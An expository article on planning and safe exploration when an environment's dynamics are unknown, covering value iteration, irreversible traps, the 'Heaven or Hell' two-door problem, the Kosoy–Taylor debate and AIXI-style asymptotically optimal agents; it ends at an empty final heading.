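# Planning in an environment whose rules are unknown, and which goals stay reachable

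## What a planner must know about its environment

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by working out beforehand where they lead. A route finder uses a road map to do this, a chess program uses the rules of chess, and a warehouse robot uses a floor plan and a description of what its motors do. The program or machine that chooses is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. To plan, the agent needs an estimate of what each action does, called its *model*. Programmers can write an exact model of chess, but not of most physical systems or a good deal of software. In those environments the agent has to learn what its actions do by trying them, and some of the actions it might try can't be undone.

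An agent that plans flawlessly can still fail to reach its goal if its model of the environment is wrong. The type of failure depends on what the model has wrong, and a grid of twelve cells is enough to show the main types.

### States, actions and the transition function

The usual formal description of an agent in an environment is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The *transition function*, also called the *dynamics*, gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. As the textbook section *Decision Processes* explains, these probabilities sum to 1 for any given s and a, because every action leads to some next state, even if it is the same state again. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step, and the agent aims to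 collect as much reward as it can. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters, such as a battery's charge.

The planner produces a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A fixed list of moves would be enough if actions always worked. The textbook chapter *Making Complex Decisions* gives an example in which they don't, a four-by-three grid where each move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips sideways the rest of the time. The plan "up, up, right, right, right" gets the agent to the goal along the planned route with probability 0.8⁵, about 33%. A policy also specifies an action for the cells the agent slips into.

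Once the planner has the transition function, computing a best policy is routine. *Value iteration* does it by working out V(s), the most reward the agent can expect from state s onward:

1. Set V₀(s) = 0 for every state.
2. For every state, compute Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γVₖ(s′)].
3. Repeat step 2 until the numbers stop changing. The best action in each state is the one that attains the maximum.

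Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, except when γ = 1, where all rewards count equally. Each sweep extends the lookahead by one move.

This method can handle danger if the planner knows about it. In the grid in *Making Complex Decisions*, one cell ends the run with a penalty of 1, and each step also carries a penalty. Under the best policy, an agent two cells from the dangerous cell takes the long way round when the step penalty is 0.04. When the step penalty is between 0.085 and 0.43, the agent takes the shortcut and risks slipping into that cell.

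All of this depends on the function supplied to step 2. Value iteration is one of the methods that the textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming* defines as computing best policies "given a perfect model of the environment". None of the three steps checks whether the model matches the environment.

### A pit that looks like floor

An agent moves on a grid of four columns and three rows. It starts in the bottom left cell, and the goal is in the top right. It can move up, down, left or right, and always goes in the direction it chooses unless a wall or the edge blocks it, in which case it stays where it is. Each move, including a blocked one, gives a reward of -1. Entering the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. The agent can also stop, which ends the run with a reward of 0 for that action. The third cell of the bottom row is a pit that looks like floor, but no move leads out of it.

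Value iteration with the correct transition function and γ = 1 settles after five sweeps on these values:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 7 | 8 | 9 | goal |
| Middle row | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Bottom row | 5 (start) | 6 | 0 (pit) | 8 |

There are ten shortest routes, each with three moves right and two up in some order. Three of them begin with two moves right and then cross the pit. An agent that knows about the pit takes one of the other seven, so avoiding it adds no moves.

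Suppose that the agent mistakes the pit for floor. Value iteration gives that cell a value of 7, all ten routes look equally good, and an agent that picks one at random falls in 30% of the time. (If it instead tosses a coin at each cell where two moves tie, it falls in 25% of the time, because two tosses must come up "right".) The planning is correct, and the model is wrong in only three of the 44 entries in its transition function (eleven cells with four moves each). Those three are the moves up, left and right out of the pit. The entry for "down" is correct because that move hits the edge whether the cell is pit or floor. The agent can observe the three errors only once it is in the pit, where it is trapped.

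Suppose instead that the agent's model wrongly marks every cell in the second column as a pit. Every route to the goal crosses that column, so value iteration returns 0 for every cell in the first. Any move carries a penalty of 1 and gains nothing, so the agent stays where it is, and the goal, five moves away, is *never tried*. Because the agent never enters the second column, it never sees anything that would correct its model, and rerunning the planner with more computing power gives the same answer.

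The third error only *delays* the agent. Suppose there is a wall between the start and the cell above it, and the agent, which now knows about the pit, believes the way is open. It tries to move up, bumps into the wall and stays at the start, and that one observation corrects the entry. The agent then plans again, goes right and then up, and arrives after six moves instead of five. In a grid without slipping, each false opening can cause only one bump, so the bumps eventually stop.

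The trapped agent and the delayed agent were both optimistic, but only the delayed agent was still free to move after it discovered its mistake. Sorting these errors into optimism and pessimism misses that difference, so the fact that optimism leads an agent to explore is not enough reason to recommend it.

### Regret, traps and mistakes that can be undone

*Regret* is how much less reward the learner collects than a reference policy that starts from the same state. A reference policy that knows the grid collects 10 − 5 = 5. The delayed agent collects 4, for a regret of 1. The agent that never tries collects 0, for a regret of 5. The trapped agent loses 2 over its two moves and, if it stops at once, finishes on −2, for a regret of 7.

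The words "from the same state" matter because some researchers instead compare the learner and the reference on the states the learner visits. By that measure, an agent at the bottom of the pit scores well from then on, because no policy could do better from there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reject the measure for this reason and give the learner and the reference the same starting state. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, likewise compare the learner with the best policy on the states that policy would visit.

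A *trap* is a state, or an action leading to one, that causes a large loss the agent can never recover. The pit is a trap, but the start cell is not, even for the agent that stays there forever. If its model were corrected, that agent would reach the goal in five moves. The goal is still *reachable* from the start cell because some policy gets there with positive probability, although the agent's current policy does not.

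If the pit is filled in and the agent can keep walking after it reaches the goal, it can get from any cell to any other in at most five moves. An environment in which every state is reachable from every other is called *communicating*, and in such an environment the agent can undo every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call this property ergodicity and describe it as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Auer and colleagues reserve "ergodic" for a stricter condition, that *every* policy eventually visits every state. Moldovan and Abbeel require that the agent can reach each state with certainty, while the definition above requires only a positive probability. The two requirements are equivalent in a communicating environment with finitely many states and known dynamics, because the agent can keep trying until it succeeds.

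Theorists like to assume that an agent can always return from wherever it goes, because this makes exploration simple. The agent can go wherever it has been least often and come back if the place is bad. Auer and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind seems necessary for any interesting bound on regret, since a learner that tries a poor action may land in a bad region and lose reward until it gets back. If it can't get back, the loss has no limit. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present the assumption as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in practice. For example, it fails for a robot helicopter that can't fly again after a crash.

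The assumption rules out getting trapped, but the agent may still never try to reach its goal. An agent that wrongly believes there are pits will stay at the start of even a completely safe grid unless its design makes it check.

### Not knowing where one is, and not knowing what one wants

Besides the dynamics, an agent may not know the current state of its environment. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sorts the classical research fields by whether the agent knows the dynamics and whether it observes the state. If it does both, the problem is control, and value iteration applies. If it knows the dynamics but cannot observe the state, the problem is filtering. The agent keeps a probability for each state it might be in, predicts how an action shifts those probabilities, and then revises them using what it observes. Two fields deal with unknown dynamics.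 They are system identification, which estimates a model from recorded behaviour, and reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to act from reward. Zhu treats the task as a separate input that someone gives the agent.

The grid shows how these problems differ. Suppose the agent has the correct map, including the pit, but doesn't know whether it is in the first or second cell of the bottom row. Moving right is harmless from the first cell and fatal from the second. With the map, the agent can work out that pushing left once will leave it in the first cell from either start, or that going up twice and then right until the run ends works from both. If it instead knows the map and its position but not which cell gives the reward of 10, it can visit every safe cell in turn without risk.

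So a correct transition function is very useful even to an agent that lacks the rest, because the agent can use it to identify irreversible moves. On some maps, though, each available move might be fatal from at least one of the places where the agent could be. The distinction between not knowing the rules and not knowing the state also depends partly on how the problem is described, since the identity of the grid can be treated as a hidden part of the state that never changes. Relatedly, Zhu observes that an agent in an unknown environment should remember its history even if it sees its state perfectly, because past transitions are evidence about the dynamics.

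### Could an agent do without a model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of agents, the environment's dynamics can be recovered from an agent's policy and the goals it serves. An agent can therefore contain a model of its environment even if it was trained by "model-free" methods, which adjust a policy directly from reward without an explicit transition function. The result complements planning, which derives a policy from dynamics and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives the goal from dynamics and a policy.

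Their method is to set the agent either-or tasks made of two incompatible sub-goals. The option it goes for reveals which one has the better chance of success, and enough such choices pin down a transition probability. Suppose that the agent can handle goals made of up to n successive sub-goals, and that its success rate always comes within a fraction δ of the best possible. Then the error in the recovered probability P is at most

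√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, a perfect agent (δ = 0) and a goal length of n = 51, the error bound is 0.1. An agent that can achieve longer goals must have a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues show that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. They also estimated these probabilities from the policies of agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly as 1/√n, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that cannot see the whole state and to agents that randomise, though the estimate is coarser for agents that randomise.

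The theorem has two gaps on the question of which goals stay reachable. First, it does not guarantee that the agent knows about rare transitions. For an event with probability 0.001, the same perfect agent with n = 51 may be off by 0.006, six times the probability. Second, the proof assumes a communicating environment, which excludes the pit. The theorem establishes that a competent agent has the knowledge, but not how it could have acquired that knowledge without falling in.

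### Acting on a belief

An agent that knows it might be wrong can do better than commit to a single model. It can hold a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible transition functions. Before any observation the belief is called the *prior*. (In work on hidden states the same word means a distribution over states.)

Suppose the agent gives probability q to the third cell of the bottom row being a pit and is sure of everything else. Standing in the second cell, it expects 6 − 7q from going right and a certain 6 from going up. Going up loses no reward, so any doubt about the third cell makes it the better choice. If a wall sits above the second cell, the way round runs back through the start and yields only 4. Going right is then better whenever q is below 2/7, about 29%. A planner that maximises expected reward will therefore step onto a cell to which it gives a one-in-four chance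 of being a pit, to save two moves. If the prize is raised from 10 to 100, the threshold drops to about 2%.

*Safe exploration* means learning about the environment while avoiding its traps. A belief about the environment helps only if it is roughly right about where the dangers are. An agent with no idea where the pits are has to treat every unvisited cell as a possible pit, so it must either step out and risk being trapped or stay home and never try. More careful reasoning will not remove this dilemma, because no learner can be guaranteed success without some further assumption.

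## Two doors, one of them a trap

An agent must go through one of two doors. Behind one it gets a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and behind the other it gets 0 at every step for ever. The agent can't tell which door is which, and it can't come back out of either. Marcus Hutter gave a version of this example in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), and Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An action the agent has never tried might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent has good reason both to try it and to avoid it.

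This agent knows much more than the one on the grid, because it sees its state, knows its goal, and lacks only one fact about the transition function. The two possible worlds are L, where the left door leads to Heaven, and R, where the right door does. Heaven is reachable in both, and an agent that knew which world it was in would get there in one move.

### Why no learner does well in both worlds

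Nothing the agent sees before it chooses depends on which world it is in, so it must behave the same way in both. However elaborate its reasoning, the only thing that matters is the probability p with which it goes left. Over T steps, a reference policy that knows the world collects T. The learner collects T if it chooses correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected regret is (1 − p)T in L and pT in R. The two figures add up to T whatever p is, and the larger of them is therefore at least T/2. For T = 1,000:

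| Chance of going left | Expected regret in L | Expected regret in R |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 100 | 900 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |

The worst-case loss is at least 500 over a thousand steps and at least 500,000 over a million, so the average loss per step never falls below a half, however long the agent runs. In most learning problems it does fall, because the learner makes its mistakes early and learns from them. If the agent could change doors after every step, for example, it would lose at most one step's reward, which averages 0.001 per step over a thousand steps. The agent behind the wrong door also finds out after one step which world it is in, but it can't use that information because it can no longer change doors.

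Tossing a coin halves the worst case in expectation, from 1,000 to 500, but the agent still has a 50% chance of spending eternity in Hell. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) points out that randomising can beat the best deterministic policy when there are several possible environments and the worst of them counts, though it can't in a single known environment.

### When a class of environments is learnable

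Learning theorists ask whether one learner can do well in every environment of a given class if it has enough time. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a precise version, which uses the discount factor γ. Scale the rewards so that the total always lies between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the agent cares about an ever longer future, and a fixed period of exploration costs it an ever smaller share of the total. A class of environments is *learnable* if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount factor, such that for every environment μ in the class

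regret(π_γ, μ) → 0 as γ → 1.

The same family has to work in every environment. With the two doors, the scaled regret is 1 − p in L and p in R, for any γ. The agent may choose a different p for each γ, but the two regrets always sum to 1, so they can't both go to 0. The class {L, R} is therefore not learnable, and neither is any larger class containing both, such as the class of all environments a computer can simulate.

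Each world by itself is trivially learnable. For the class {L}, the policy "go left" has no regret. So learnability is a property of the whole class, and inspecting one environment isn't enough to tell whether an agent could have learned it.

A class that contains a trap can still be learnable. Suppose that the agent may wait outside for a reward of 0 per step, and that after ten steps a lamp lights up over the good door. An agent that waits for the lamp has a regret of 10 in either world, which is 1% of the reward available in a thousand steps and 0.001% of that in a million. The class is then learnable, even though going through the bad door is still irreversible. But the agent has to know that the lamp marks the good door. If its class also contains worlds in which the lamp marks the bad door, the agent can't use the lamp to choose between the doors, and the class is unlearnable again.

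*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) contains an example with the same structure. A multi-environment MDP is a finite list of environments that share their states and actions but have different transition functions. The example has three environments and three possible guesses, and each guess leads to the target in only one environment. Before guessing, the agent can ask two harmless questions whose answers depend on the environment. If it asks them first, it is certain to reach the target whichever environment it is in.

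### Choosing by a prior

Suppose the agent has no lamp and no questions to ask, but its prior gives L a probability of 0.9. Over a thousand steps, going left then has an expected reward of 900 and going right has 100, so the agent should go left. A policy that maximises expected reward under the agent's belief is called *Bayes-optimal*, and one exists here as in any other environment.

The agent has no guarantee, since it loses all 1,000 if the world is R. Its expected regret under its own prior, called the *Bayesian regret*, is 100, and it remains a tenth of the available reward however long the run. The agent can still use the prior to decide whether information is worth waiting for. It should wait for the lamp if it will light up in fewer than 100 steps, and otherwise go left at once.

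When a class is learnable, the prior matters much less. For a learnable class with at most countably many environments, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows that Bayes-optimal policies learn the class, as long as the prior gives every environment positive probability. Their regret goes to 0 even in environments that are unlikely under the prior. With the two doors, the agent can't use experience to correct its prior in time to avoid the trap.

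Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, compare environments chosen by an adversary with environments drawn at random from a known prior. For a broad family of goals, they prove that the best success probability an agent can guarantee against the adversary equals the best it can achieve under the least favorable prior. If L has probability q, the best chance of reaching Heaven is the larger of q and 1 − q. This is lowest at q = 1/2, where it is 1/2, the same probability the coin toss guarantees.

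With two doors, finding the Bayes-optimal choice takes one comparison. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, reports that the general problem becomes NP-hard once traps are allowed. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no algorithm solves them in polynomial time unless P = NP. Kosoy had posed the problem's difficulty as an open question, and another researcher's answer more or less settled it. The problem remains NP-hard even if every environment on the list is deterministic and the computing time may grow polynomially with the number of states, actions and hypotheses. Even getting within a margin of order 1/N of the best value, for N hypotheses, is NP-hard.

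Exact Bayes-optimality is intractable without traps too, but there an agent can approach it by a simple method called *posterior sampling*:

1. Draw one transition function at random from the current belief.
2. Follow the best policy for that transition function for a while.
3. Update the belief on what happened, and repeat.

Each round requires planning in only one known environment, which value iteration can handle. The agent loses a limited amount of reward on a bad draw and learns something from it, so over a long run the shortfall becomes negligible. With the two doors and the prior of 0.9, however, the method draws R a tenth of the time and goes right. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 100 = 820 instead of 900, and the gap stays at 8% of the total however long the run is. In an environment with many traps, the agent keeps drawing, and Kosoy expects it to walk into nearly all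 of them eventually.

Asking for certain success instead of the best average doesn't make the computation easier. van der Vegt and colleagues prove that deciding whether a single policy reaches the target with probability 1 in every listed environment is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Earlier work found a polynomial-time method for exactly two environments, so the difficulty comes from the number of environments. The weights in the prior don't affect the answer, because the policy must be certain to succeed in an environment with a probability of 0.001 just as in one with a probability of 0.5.

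### Kosoy and Taylor on what to demand of an agent

Kosoy raised the two-door example with Jessica Taylor, another AI alignment researcher, in the comments on Kosoy's 2018 research agenda. In that version, the doors are buttons, and an agent that doesn't press one within a minute goes to Hell. Kosoy and Taylor disagreed about how to define good behaviour in an unknown environment.

Kosoy wanted regret that shrinks in every environment of some suitable class. L and R can't both belong to such a class, so Kosoy asked what assumption would rule out at least one of them. Kosoy insisted on shrinking regret because intelligence seems to work in the actual world, not merely on average over imagined ones. A Bayes-optimal agent can do very badly in the actual world through what Kosoy calls "Bayesian paranoia". If the agent gives enough probability to the idea that lifting its left arm will send it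 to hell, it never lifts the arm and never learns otherwise. The agent on the grid that stayed at the start for fear of imaginary pits had the same problem. Kosoy thinks that some optimism is part of rationality and has a good record. The first people to experiment with electricity and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world, and they had few other ways to make progress.

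Taylor would keep both worlds as possibilities and drop the demand that regret shrink. On this view, the agent should maximise expected utility under a fixed prior, and guarantees about long-run optimality suit bounded optimisation problems but not decisions that steer a civilisation. If animals have good priors, Taylor argued, it is because evolution tried many and kept the ones that worked. Kosoy replied that evolution may explain how an animal got its prior, but not why any simple prior does well in this universe.

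Only Taylor's standard, expected utility, helps an agent that has a minute to press a button. With a prior of 0.9 on L, expected utility favours left by 900 to 100. The shrinking-regret standard gives the agent no reason to prefer left to right, even with that prior, because no policy achieves shrinking regret in both worlds. But an agent with a prior of 0.1 on L would go right just as firmly, and by Taylor's standard it would be behaving equally well. The example therefore doesn't resolve Kosoy's worry about where good priors come from.

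Kosoy also noticed that whether the doors contain a trap depends on how one writes down the uncertainty. Suppose a fair coin inside the environment decides which door leads to Heaven. There is now one environment instead of two, and its best policy collects 500 on average. Every choice of door achieves that, so the regret is 0, even though the agent goes to Hell as often as before. A low regret is therefore reassuring only if the reference policy has the information one would want the agent to have.

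The third candidate was a condition on the world, which must allow an agent to learn enough about each trap before reaching it. Kosoy sketched this as a succession of learners, each more powerful than the last. The weakest falls into traps at a low rate and runs so briefly that it probably avoids them altogether. Each later learner starts with the observations of the one before, so its rate is low as well. As evidence that the world is roughly like this, Kosoy pointed to evolution, which in billions of years has produced no gene sequence that destroyed all life on Earth.

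Taylor wasn't convinced, and argued that most species have gone extinct, that people dealt with ozone-damaging chemicals by thinking as well as by learning, and that trial and error alone would not be enough to prevent a nuclear war. Taylor didn't object to studying the condition, but did object to treating algorithms that depend on it as safe in the real world, which probably doesn't satisfy it. Suppose an agent sees a 5% chance that nuclear war is beneficial because it would eliminate other destructive technologies. Posterior sampling would then start a war with a probability of 5% in each round. If the belief didn't change in the meantime, the risk of war over twenty rounds would be 64%.

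Kosoy answered that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, or at least greatly reduce its probability. The agent's initial policy favours the likelier view that war is bad, so it loses value much faster if the pro-war hypothesis is true. Kosoy then proposed a formula for a prior that favours worlds in which the agent can learn without losing much value. Taylor called the formula a hack because it assumes that the world is benign without explaining why. Taylor instead argued that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, most actions have local effects that die away, and small things often serve as models of large ones. Kosoy found these reasons plausible and interpreted several of them as saying that the world is effectively reversible as long as nobody disturbs it too much.

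The bare doors fail this third condition because nothing comes before the choice, while the doors with a lamp meet it. This classification seems right, but it doesn't help an agent already standing in front of the bare doors.

Kosoy later wrote that, for priors with traps in general, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is the only obvious thing to require, which is close to Taylor's position. But Kosoy also looked for special cases where more can be required. In one proposal, each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that would be safe if it were true. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every hypothesis it hasn't yet excluded, so more actions become available as its observations exclude hypotheses. With the bare doors, no action is safe in both worlds, so the agent is stuck. With the lamp, the agent can safely wait in both worlds until the light excludes one, and then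 the correct door becomes available. A computer can check in polynomial time whether such an agent will get stuck, whereas Kosoy reports that checking whether an arbitrary prior is learnable is NP-hard.

### Three ways out

Plaut and colleagues group the literature by the assumption researchers use to avoid the problem. Most assume that *errors are recoverable*. Some let the agent start again at regular intervals. If it returned to the doors every ten steps, it would lose at most 10 in total and choose correctly from then on. Others assume a communicating environment, in which the agent can find its own way back.

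Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, require only that the agent can recover the best long-run average reward after any finite series of actions, even if it can't return to the same state. Under this condition alone, they prove that some policy's average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best again and again, though it may drop in between. For the average to settle at the best value, recovery must also be fast enough that the loss after k bad actions is a vanishing fraction of k. Both results hold for any countable class of such environments. For environments that don't meet the recovery condition, they define a fallback target, the best average still attainable after the worst possible history. In the two-door example, that target is 0, and every policy meets it.

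Plaut and colleagues also place in this group the researchers who judge an agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. Hutter moved in this direction in his original discussion of heaven and hell, where he suggested counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward. Choosing the wrong door then counts as one error, not as the loss of T. Hutter thought this fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose correctly. It is a reasonable way to assign blame, though the agent remains in hell after choosing the wrong door. The idea leads to a standard called asymptotic optimality.

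A smaller group assumes *prior knowledge*. In some of this work, the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic. In the rest, it has regular resets and one policy known to be completely safe. In the two-door example, a warning about the right door excludes world R and leaves only one world in the class. A safe policy would have to go through the good door, so giving the agent that policy would tell it which door is good.

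The least common assumption is *outside help*. The agent may ask a mentor, which is a person or program that shows what it would do in the current state. With the two doors, one question is enough if the mentor picks the right door. Plaut and colleagues make this assumption and prove that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. They measure regret against the mentor, so an agent that follows a mistaken mentor into Hell has a regret of 0.

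Kosoy has also studied an agent that sometimes hands control to a human adviser. One reader of the 2018 agenda asked why we should expect there to be an adviser who reliably avoids catastrophic actions. Kosoy partly concedes this point in the agenda. Children can explore freely because their parents keep them away from the worst dangers, and the parents learned about those dangers from earlier generations or inherited some caution genetically. But if humanity is treated as a single agent, it had no parent to protect it, so some other assumption has to explain how it avoided its traps.

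## Agents built to learn any computable environment

No agent can achieve shrinking regret in every computable environment, because some choices, like the one between the two doors, can't be undone. Theorists have therefore sought a weaker guarantee, that the agent eventually acts as well as it can from whatever situation it has reached. Agents with this guarantee exist, but the exploration they need is dangerous, and an agent that follows its prior instead may not explore at all.

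### AIXI

Hutter defined an idealised agent called AIXI in the same 2000 work that contains the heaven and hell example. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Nobody tells it what the states are, so it bases each action on its whole history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward for every history and action. AIXI has three parts:

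1. *A prior over all computable environments.* Each environment gets a weight w(ν) of about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on some chosen reference computer. Ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand.
2. *A mixture.* AIXI predicts with ξ = Σ w(ν)ν, the weighted average of all these environments, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every step.
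3. *A planner.* AIXI takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ.

With discount factor γ, the value V of a policy after a history is (1 − γ) times the expected sum of discounted future rewards. Constant rewards of 0 and 1 therefore have values of 0 and 1, respectively.

No computer can run AIXI exactly. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes agents of this family as models of rational behaviour rather than practical algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in a narrow sense, because no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, although other agents do better in particular environments. This is Taylor's standard from the two-door debate, applied to the largest available class of environments. Faced with the two doors, AIXI chooses the one that leads to Heaven in the environments with more total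 weight, so its choice depends on the reference computer.

### Two definitions of learning to act well

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined two versions of the weaker demand in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Let h be the history up to step t, V\*(h) the best value any policy could get from h onward in the true environment, and V^π(h) the value of the agent's own policy π.

- The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as t grows, with probability 1.
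- It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this shortfall over all steps so far goes to 0.

A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes for ever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

AIXI meets neither definition. Hutter had conjectured that it was weakly optimal, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI can stop exploring too early. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example with a simpler Bayesian agent whose discount factor is 0.9. Button A always gives a reward of 1/2. Button B gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to B always giving 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible starting step i.

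At step 0 there is a 1/4 chance that B already gives a reward. Trying B once, and going back to A if B gives 0, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying B, so the agent should explore. But if it presses B at step 100 and gets 0, its probability that B will never give a reward becomes 102/103, and another try is worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. That is less than 0.5, so the agent presses A from then on, which is the correct decision given its beliefs. If B starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent misses half the available reward at every later step and never finds out.

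Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that their proof covers only deterministic policies. In the proof's first world, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long unbroken runs of "down". If the agent is deterministic, it makes no more of them after some definite step T. A second world is identical up to T, but after T a long run of "down" makes a reward of 1 permanently available. The agent never discovers this and stays at least 1/4 below the best value.

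An agent that randomises has no such T. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, the probability goes to 0, but the agent never stops exploring. It explores about seven times in the first thousand steps and fourteen in the first million. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this property to build Inq, which explores more often the more it expects to learn. They proved that Inq is strongly optimal in every computable environment if it doesn't become more and more farsighted over time. Inq decides at each step whether to continue an exploratory expedition, because committing to long ones would repeatedly make its value drop sharply.

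A fixed exploration schedule, such as exploring with probability 1/t at step t, isn't enough by itself. If an opportunity comes up only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent on that schedule will explore it just once on average in its entire lifetime.

Other agents have somewhat weaker guarantees. Lattimore and Hutter's own agent explores in random bursts of growing length and is weakly optimal in deterministic computable environments if it discounts future rewards by the same factor γ at each step (geometric discounting). Leike proved that the expected shortfall of posterior sampling goes to 0, but the method isn't strongly optimal because it sticks with each sampled environment for a while. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces the most recent of these agents, AIQI, which predicts its own future reward for each action instead of modeling its environment. AIQI's shortfall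 eventually stays below any margin chosen in advance if the correct prediction rule is among those it considers.

### Why a trapped agent passes the test

V\*(h) and V^π(h) are both calculated from the agent's actual history. Once the agent has gone through either door, all policies do equally well, so the difference between the two values is 0. Every policy therefore counts as strongly asymptotically optimal, even one that always chooses the wrong door. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this and thought it was unavoidable when an agent has to learn in an environment where mistakes can be permanent.

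In the class of all computable environments, even a careful agent generally can't be asymptotically optimal and also avoid traps. A trap might have a large reward behind it, and an agent that must do well in every environment has to check. Leike concluded that in such a class an agent either gets caught in a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal.

The guarantee implies more when the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike proved that if the agent can regain almost all the lost value after any run of mistakes, and the discounting meets certain conditions, then whenever the expected shortfall shrinks to zero, the average regret per step does too.

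### The agent that tries everything

Cohen and colleagues formalised this worry as a theorem. An event is *accessible* if the agent keeps meeting some recognisable situation from which a computable policy would cause the event within a fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed probability ε. They proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and the true environment satisfies one assumption, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

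They are mainly concerned with one event, the agent's destruction. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated, reasoning that a person or an autopilot with no means of destroying itself has lost most of its other abilities too. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any event.

The proof shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Take any course of action, such as pressing a red button:

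1. Suppose that the agent presses the button exactly n times and never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until press number n + 1, and then pays the maximum reward for ever.
3. Since the agent never makes that press, its history is the same in both environments. In the second, the best value is 1 every time the button is within reach, while the agent's own value stays below 1. Its shortfall doesn't vanish, which contradicts the guarantee.
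4. So the agent presses the button infinitely often. If each press destroys it with probability at least ε, it survives n presses with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.001, the chance of survival is at most 37% after a thousand presses and less than 0.005% after ten thousand. The same argument applies to courses of action with many steps. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents: either the event happens, or the opportunities for it stop taking up a positive share of the agent's time.

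The assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1. Step 3 depends on it because an agent sure of nearly maximal reward forever has nothing to gain from an imagined heaven and can stop pressing buttons. The assumption seems mild, since it allows maximal rewards infinitely often as long as they don't fill nearly all of the future the agent cares about. A designer could break it by giving the agent almost the maximum reward whatever it does, but Cohen and colleagues point out that this would basically freeze the agent's policy. They add that the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, including Inq and posterior sampling, try everything even when a heaven is available.

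AIQI will also eventually carry out a fatal sequence of actions if one is always available, because at every step it picks a random action with a fixed probability τ. With two actions and τ = 0.01, it takes any given action with probability at least 0.005, so it carries out a given sequence of three with probability at least 0.005³, or one in eight million.

The guarantee is a much bigger assumption than No Heaven. An agent that must do well in every computable environment has to allow for one in which the first thousand presses of a button do nothing and the next leads to paradise. It has no evidence for this possibility, which an agent that knew something about buttons would dismiss. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would turn into flying, and being bothered that the question could never be settled. A strongly optimal agent would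 have to jump to find out. Giving up the guarantee seems more reasonable, and Cohen and colleagues do so by proposing an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to match the mentor's performance.

### The agent that tries nothing

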